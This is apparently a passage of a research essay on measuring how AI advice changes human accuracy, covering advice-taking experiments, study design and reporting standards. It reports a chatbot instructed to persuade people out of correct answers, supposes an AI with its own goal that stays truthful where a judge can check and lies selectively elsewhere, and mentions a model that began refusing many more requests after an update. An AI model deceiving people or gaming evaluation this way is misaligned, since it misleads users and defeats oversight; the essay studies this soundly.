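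People who saw the advice every time copied it less than half as often as people who saw it occasionally. Within the group that saw it at random, participants who happened to see it less often followed it more closely. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and suspect that people become used to advice that is always there, though their design does not isolate the cause.

The experiment also shows that earlier advice can contaminate a baseline. People who never saw the algorithm's advice gave a risk of zero in 10.5% of their estimates, and those estimates were more accurate than average. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero, and people who saw its advice every time almost never did either, even in the estimates they made before seeing each piece of advice. Their "unaided" estimates were therefore partly the algorithm's, and lacked most of the zeros that people used well without it.

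The participants were not judges, and a judge who had seen thousands of defendants might need the algorithm less, or trust it less.

### Assistants that are always wrong

The theory's formula for comparing two advisers assumes that recipients treat both alike. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

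In the first four conversations, the chatbot was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it argued against every participant's answer. Differences between the groups in the fifth conversation therefore show the effect of the chatbot's record.

| Participants persuaded in the fifth conversation | Chatbot previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
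|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, told the truth after each conversation | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, never told | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure of their answer and right, told the truth | 67% | | 21% |
| Sure of their answer and right, never told | 38% | | 48% |

Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation trusted the chatbot less if it had been wrong, but among those who weren't told, its accuracy had no detectable effect on trust. The groups in the second row had only 35 to 50 people each, too few to reliably detect a fall from 90% to 80%, which would take about 200 per group by the earlier power calculation. But they would very likely have detected a fall as large as the one in the first row, and the last two rows, from a larger experiment with 420 people, show the same contrast.

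In the last row, nearly half of the people whose chatbot had been wrong all four times let it talk them out of their most confident correct answer. These people could not tell a good adviser from a bad one, but a tester with an answer key could clearly tell the difference from their results. With feedback, people learned to resist the bad chatbot, which protected their scores but made those scores a poorer guide to how bad the chatbot was.

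Almost none of this shows up in average accuracy. In the first experiment, 79% of participants switched to the chatbot's answer, but the share who were right about the final question only went from 51% before the conversation to 47% afterwards. The chatbot argued for the correct answer about half the time, so the mistakes it corrected and the mistakes it caused roughly cancelled out.

The experiments provide less evidence about ability. The researchers recorded participants' confidence, and each extra 10 points was associated with 11% to 24% lower odds that the chatbot would persuade them. But confidence was a poor guide to knowledge. Participants were very sure of their answers to the questions used in the early conversations, and the researchers had deliberately picked equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A confident person who is wrong will reject good advice, which hides its quality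 just as a confident expert's rejection of bad advice does.

Participants' confidence in their answers seemed to make some difference to whether the truth was more persuasive than a falsehood. On questions where they had little idea of the answer, the chatbot was no more convincing when it was right. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, which concerned answers people felt sure of, it persuaded 84% when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. People may need to know something about a subject before a true argument sounds better to them than a false one. But this comparison was exploratory, and the same clear gap did not appear in the first conversations of the third experiment.

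### When better advice reduces effort

Recipients can also respond to better advice by working less. Dell'Acqua gives a simple model of this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Suppose a recruiter can accept an AI's recommendation or spend effort checking it, and checking always leads to the right decision. Checking is then worth the effort only if the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds some threshold, such as 10%.

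With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the recruiter checks every recommendation and makes no mistakes. With one that is right 95% of the time, the recruiter stops checking and makes 5 mistakes in 100. A perfect AI brings the mistakes back to zero. Better advice therefore leads to worse results over part of this range. The recruiter is behaving sensibly, because they value the effort saved more than the accuracy lost, but the employer may value the accuracy more.

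To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at maths to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so the correct answers were known. Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three systems, and their instructions stated the system's accuracy. Two were real algorithms, right about 75% and 85% of the time. The third reported the correct answer, and the instructions described it as right more than 99% of the time.

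The main results cover the last 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The figures below add the estimated effects to the scores of recruiters without AI.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recruiters (% correct) | 72.3 | 75.4 | 74.4 | 84.8 |
| Less experienced (% correct) | 69.9 | 70.3 | 72.4 | 86.7 |
| More experienced (% correct) | 73.2 | 76.3 | 74.2 | 84.1 |
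| Seconds per application, all recruiters | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

The 85% AI was 10 points more accurate than the 75% AI, but the recruiters who used it did one point worse, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision, the group with the weaker AI did better, with borderline statistical significance (p of 0.05 or 0.06). The experiment is therefore weak evidence that better advice made recruiters worse, and stronger evidence that making the advice 10 points more accurate did not improve their results, even though they could have improved by about 25 points.

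The time recruiters spent on each application only partly supports the explanation based on effort. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent 10 seconds longer on each application than the other recruiters, a clear difference. But those with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the difference reflects the weaker AI slowing recruiters down more than the better AI making them less attentive. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of sections recruiters opened in each application, hardly differed between groups.

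The model also assumes that checking leads to the right answer, but recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that a recruiter who simply copied the AI that was 85% accurate would have scored about 85%. Collins would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert. Even the recruiters with the perfect AI wrongly overruled it about 15% of the time.

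The two rows for experience fit the main argument that highly capable recipients hide the quality of assistance. Moving from the 75% AI to the perfect one raised less experienced recruiters' scores by 16 points and more experienced recruiters' scores by 8. The experienced recruiters relied more on their own judgment, so their results showed less of the difference between the systems. This contrast could be chance, though, because each group had only about 12 recruiters with less experience, and recruiters rated their own experience.

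Another problem with the comparison, raised by Collins, is that the instructions described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Recruiters may have responded to those words instead of the accuracy figures. Using the same words for both systems and changing only the percentages would show whether they did.

The two systems also differed in which applicants they misjudged. Dell'Acqua does not report recruiters' accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations, but the published averages allow a rough calculation. Recruiters with the 75% AI followed it about 53% of the time and were about as accurate as it was. In every 100 applications, they must therefore have corrected roughly 24 of its 25 mistakes and overruled about 23 of its right recommendations. Recruiters with the 85% AI corrected only about half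 of its mistakes.

Correcting 24 mistakes out of 25 is surprisingly good for recruiters who were right 72% of the time on their own. If the calculation is even roughly right, the weaker AI's mistakes were easy for them to spot, perhaps because they concerned applicants whom most people would judge correctly. The better AI's mistakes may have been harder to spot. That would explain much of the result even if recruiters tried equally hard with both AIs.

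### What artificial errors leave out

Dell'Acqua used real algorithms and so could not control where they made mistakes. Researchers can control this by planting mistakes, but planted mistakes may differ from the ones recipients encounter in practice.

An adviser's real mistakes are often ones that the recipient would also make. An experimenter who plants wrong answers at random will include many that are obviously wrong to a competent recipient, and so will underestimate the harm an adviser can do. In the arithmetic experiments, whether a mistake was typical or unfamiliar changed Gemma-4-31B's acceptance rate tenfold.

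Planted mistakes also come from an adviser that knows, or could work out, that it is wrong. Jones and colleagues have some direct evidence that sincere mistakes may be more convincing than assigned ones. In one of their experiments, people took the chatbot's place and argued for answers the researchers had assigned. Advisers defending a false answer they had themselves believed persuaded 43% of their partners in the final conversation, compared with 26% for advisers defending a false answer they had originally rejected. The sample was small and the difference in those conversations was only borderline significant (p = 0.051), though the same pattern appeared across all the conversations in which adviser and partner disagreed.

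GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded that the answer it had been assigned to defend was wrong, and the researchers dropped the six questions where this happened most before running their last experiment. The remaining conversations are more persuasive, but they leave out falsehoods that are hard to defend, which real assistants may sometimes give by mistake.

An AI that deceives people for its own reasons might behave differently from one instructed to defend the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on current models being able to imitate dishonest behaviour reasonably well when told to. An instructed model has no reason to lie selectively, but a model with its own goal could be truthful on every question the judge can check and lie only on the few that matter to that goal. An average over randomly assigned sides would provide little information about those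 few questions.

Most of these experiments also have people choose between two answers or give a single number, with advice that is plainly right or wrong. Much real advice is partly right, leaves out something important or answers a slightly different question. When people in ChatBench failed questions that GPT-4o could always answer alone, the most common problem was that GPT-4o had not given them a clear answer.

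Finally, people may trust an adviser less if it is wrong half the time, which is much worse than most are used to. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment followed the AI in about 53%, 74% or 85% of cases, depending on how accurate they thought it was. If P⁺ and P⁻ come from an experiment where half the advice is wrong, using them in the formula for an adviser that is right 95% of the time will probably overstate how carefully people check its advice.

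## Designing a study that separates adviser from recipient

Subtracting the baseline is not enough to compare two advisers if researchers tested them on different people. Suppose adviser A raises a recipient's log-odds of success by 1.0 and adviser B raises them by 0.2. One team tests A on experts, who succeed 95.3% of the time alone, and measures an uplift of 2.9 points. Another team tests B on novices, who succeed 50% of the time alone, and measures 5.0 points. Both teams subtracted correctly, but anyone comparing their results would wrongly conclude that B is the better adviser.

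Testing both advisers on both groups restores the order.

| Success rate (uplift in points) | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 95.3% | 50.0% |
| With adviser A | 98.2% (+2.9) | 73.1% (+23.1) |
| With adviser B | 96.1% (+0.8) | 55.0% (+5.0) |

Dividing each uplift by the headroom would also have put A first, because A gave the experts 62% of the points they had left to gain and B gave the novices only 10%. But this overcorrects, because A's figure is 62% with experts and only 46% with novices. If two teams tested identical advisers, the adviser tested on experts would look better. Converting the scores to log-odds works perfectly here, but only because the example assumes that an adviser raises every recipient's log-odds by the same amount. To check that assumption, researchers have to give the same adviser to recipients of different ability.

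### Measuring ability and choosing questions

Suppose a tax office wants to choose between two AI assistants for the staff who answer the public's questions. The staff range from new recruits to veterans, and 180 of them take part in a study.

The office first tests everyone without AI, on questions it will not use again, to estimate each person's solo ability before any advice can affect it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends collecting such a measure before assigning people to groups, then using it both to form the groups and to analyse the results.

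Three questions, the number most ChatBench participants answered alone, would be too few to estimate a participant's ability. A question of medium difficulty carries 0.25 units of information, so three questions on their own give a standard error of about 1.2 log-odds, roughly the difference between getting 50% and 75% of the questions right. Twenty-five questions reduce it to 0.4, roughly the difference between 50% and 60%.

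A short test can also make equally skilled staff look like separate weak and strong groups. Suppose every member of staff has a 60% chance of getting each question right on a ten-question test. By luck alone, about a sixth of them will get four or fewer right, averaging 36%, and another sixth will get eight or more right, averaging 83%. If the office calls these groups weak and strong and then gives them an assistant that has no effect on their answers, both will score about 60% on the next test. The assistant will appear to have raised the weak group's score by 24 points and lowered the strong group's by 23.

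Regression to the mean probably distorted the results of the Alibaba trial. To guard against it, the office needs a comparison group without AI at each level of ability, and it needs to measure the groups' baselines with different questions from the ones used to form the groups.

Next, the office needs questions that staff are neither sure to get right nor sure to get wrong. It tries out a large pool of questions on people who will not be in the main study. For each level of ability, it keeps the questions that between 30% and 80% of people at that level get right without help. Veterans and recruits will then answer mostly different questions, but they need some in common so that the office can use item response theory to put everyone on one scale.

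As in *SkillsBench*, choosing questions this way makes differences in the help easier to see but probably overstates its value in ordinary work.

### Assigning the assistants

The office divides the staff into three levels of ability. Within each level, it randomly assigns 20 people to assistant A, 20 to assistant B and 20 to no assistant. Because assignment is random, the difference in results between the A and B groups at each level is the effect of changing the adviser for recipients of that ability.

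If everyone answers 20 questions, there are 400 answers for each combination of level and assistant. For advisers as different as A and B in the opening example, the required number under the earlier formula was roughly 100 to 230 answers at baselines between 35% and 80%. The extra answers are included because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

The office could instead have everyone use both assistants, each on different questions. Riedl and Weidmann note that each ChatBench participant used only one model, so the data cannot show whether a person works better with one than with the other. Having everyone use both would show this, and would keep differences between people from blurring the comparison. People may carry over what they learned from the first assistant to the second, so half the staff should start with each.

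An adviser's effect depends on its interface as well as its model. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial that gave about 1,000 school pupils either no AI or GPT-4 with one of two interfaces. On practice problems, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than pupils without AI, and those with a version that gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better. On a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI, while the hints group had no detectable deficit. To compare two models, the tax office should give them the same interface.

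The study also has to keep the models from changing while it runs. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing many more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

### Recording an answer before and after advice

For each question, staff give an answer, see the assistant's advice and then answer again. Psychologists call this a judge-adviser system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical version, in which people also say how confident they are in each answer.

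People have little reason to think hard about their answer before advice if only their final answer counts. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), students made forecasts before and after advice, and the first forecast counted for 25% of each round's score.

Confidence ratings are especially useful with strong recipients, who rarely change their answers. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) measures an adviser's influence by how much people's confidence changes after the advice. If a veteran goes from fairly sure to certain because the assistant agrees, the assistant has influenced them even though their answer is the same.

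Asking people for a first answer can itself change the result, because they may anchor on that answer. Answering first may also help them. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites research in which people relied less on an AI's mistakes when they made their own decision first. In the ChatBench experiment by Chang and colleagues, answering first narrowed the gap between the two models from 9 points to 6, though chance could explain the change.

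The office can check for this by letting some randomly chosen members of each group go straight to the assistant. Their scores are the better guide to everyday performance if staff will normally use the assistant that way.

The baseline should come from the group with no assistant, because people who receive advice learn from it, and this affects their first answers to later questions. The group with no assistant should also answer each question twice, because some people correct themselves on a second look.

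### Separating gains from losses

The two answers show how often advice turned a wrong answer into a right one, and how often it did the opposite. These invented counts match the success rates in the opening example:

| Per 1,000 answers | Right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with A | 500 | 280 | 49 | 731 |
| Novices with B | 500 | 130 | 80 | 550 |
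| Experts with A | 953 | 34 | 5 | 982 |
| Experts with B | 953 | 20 | 12 | 961 |

The experts' final scores with A and B differ by only 21 answers in 1,000, but they corrected 34 of their 47 mistakes with A and only 20 with B. Adviser B also led them to abandon 12 right answers, which the small net gain of 8 doesn't show. However, experts make so few mistakes that a group with 400 answers would have only about 19 to correct, which is another reason to give them harder questions.

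Harmful changes can be common. Noti and Chen reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release. In 36% of cases, the person's first prediction was more accurate than the algorithm's. Seeing the algorithm's prediction made people less accurate in 32% of those cases.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures uptake on questions where the person and the AI initially disagree, because when they agree, it is hard to tell whether the person is relying on the advice. The *switch fraction* is the share of these questions on which the person changes to the AI's answer.

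Researchers have not agreed on how to judge whether people rely on advice appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three schemes. Switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Raw counts of such cases are easier to compare between studies than the labels.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways of using advice badly: following it too often or too rarely, and following it on the wrong questions. Suppose a member of staff disagrees with the assistant on 100 questions, each with two possible answers. Fifty questions involve arithmetic, and the assistant is right on 45 of them. The other 50 concern a recent change in the law, and it is right on only 15. The best policy is to follow the assistant on arithmetic and ignore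 it on the law, which gives 45 right answers on arithmetic and 35 on the law, or 80 in total.

Priya follows the assistant on half of each kind of question and gets 50 right. She follows it as often as the best policy does, but cannot tell when it is likely to be right. Tom follows it on only 20 questions, all of them arithmetic, and gets 56 right. He can tell when to trust it, but does not follow it often enough. Both could do much better with the same assistant, so replacing it because of these scores would be a mistake.

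### Fitting the model

The office can now combine all the answers in one model:

log-odds of a right final answer = w × solo ability − question difficulty + adviser's contribution

The weight w is 1 for people working alone and can be lower with AI, as it was in ChatBench. The office most wants to know the difference between the two assistants' contributions, because this difference accounts for who used each assistant and which questions they answered.

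The model can also include a separate w for each assistant, to test whether one suits veterans and the other recruits. If so, there may be no single best assistant, and the office should choose separately for each group.

*Principles and Guidelines* suggests that this test needs about four times the sample needed for the average difference. Suppose the office compares the A–B difference among veterans with the A–B difference among recruits. Each difference comes from half the sample, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again. If the effect the office is looking for is also half as large as the average difference, it needs 16 times the sample.

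Finally, to measure advice quality, the office should have each assistant answer the same questions alone, with as much freedom to write as it has in the chat.

### Cheaper designs and their costs

Many researchers cannot afford all of this. The easiest alternative is to recruit weaker recipients, who have more to gain from help. But they may fail however good the help is, and their results may not apply to experts. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers' time was too expensive.

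People who are new to a subject should not also be new to AI, or a small uplift may only mean that they did not know how to use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, gives the example of participants who do not realise they can upload photos of their experiments. It suggests training both the AI group and the comparison group to use AI.

When most people fail the whole task, researchers can score each step separately. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for detailed description instead of formal hypothesis tests in uplift studies, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. Watching where people get stuck can reveal that they had good advice but could not carry it out, which a pass rate would not show. But researchers cannot reliably rank two advisers from a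 few descriptions unless the difference is very large.

Another option is to handicap capable recipients by withholding information or limiting their time, as Anthropic did with its five-minute limit. But a handicapped expert still differs from a novice. A tax expert without reference books will still notice an absurd figure. Time limits can also change uptake as well as the baseline. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists examining tissue samples gave their own first judgement slightly more weight than the AI's advice, but the advice seemed to influence them more under time pressure. An adviser may therefore appear to have more effect under a time limit partly because people check it less, so the test is fair only if they normally work under similar time pressure.

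Harder tasks are usually a better choice for experts, who can then work as they normally do. The main difficulties are finding enough of these tasks and establishing the right answers. A task that is hard because it is artificial has little value. As a researcher who studies cyberattacks told Paskov and colleagues, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" The adviser may also be worse at hard tasks than at ordinary ones, so its ranking on one kind may not hold on the other.

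Having specialists rate the advice removes the recipient's influence but introduces the raters' biases. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes research in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, although the label did not change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice. Raters should therefore not know where the advice came from. Even a fair rating does not show whether the people who need the advice could follow it.

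When accuracy is close to its maximum, time and effort may still show a difference. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a randomised study in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers. AI saved them time and helped them recover when they got stuck. But the researchers had no answer key, so they could not tell whether the faster work was correct. The participants were also co-authors of the study and may have wanted the AI to do well.

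Effort can also reveal how much help people take up. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could pay for hints that were always correct. People asked for an average of 6.7 hints at the lower price and 3.3 at nearly twice that price. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, but the quality of the hints never changed, so it cannot explain the difference.

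Wu and colleagues also used people's scores in the middle period to predict how they would do in the last round of puzzles, which had no hints. The predictions were too high for people who had used hints and too low for the rest. A high score with help is therefore a poor substitute for a solo test, whether the aim is to measure recipients or advisers.

### What to report

Published uplift figures often lack the information readers need to interpret them. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that AI developers' reports may not even make clear whether participants had a day or a week.

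*Principles and Guidelines* offers a template that names the population, the kind of access to AI, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison group and the study period. That is a good start, but a report could follow it and still leave out how well people did alone. A report should also give:

- The baseline on the same tasks, and which tools the comparison group could use.
- Results with and without help at each level of ability, with the number of people at each level and how the researchers measured ability.
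- The share of tasks at the ceiling and at the floor, meaning those that everyone or no one completed without help, and the number of attempts at each. If five people each have an 80% chance of completing a task, all five will succeed about a third of the time, so a few attempts can make a task look easier than it is.
- Uptake, including how many people used the help, how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and whether people had to answer before seeing the advice.
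- The adviser's own score on the same tasks, if it can do them alone.

Suppose a study reports only that an assistant raised people's accuracy by one point. If people scored 98% alone, the assistant could be excellent or mediocre. If they scored 60% alone and rarely changed their answers even though the assistant scored 90%, the problem is that they didn't use its advice. If they scored 60% alone and copied nearly everything they were told by an assistant that scored 61%, the problem is the advice.
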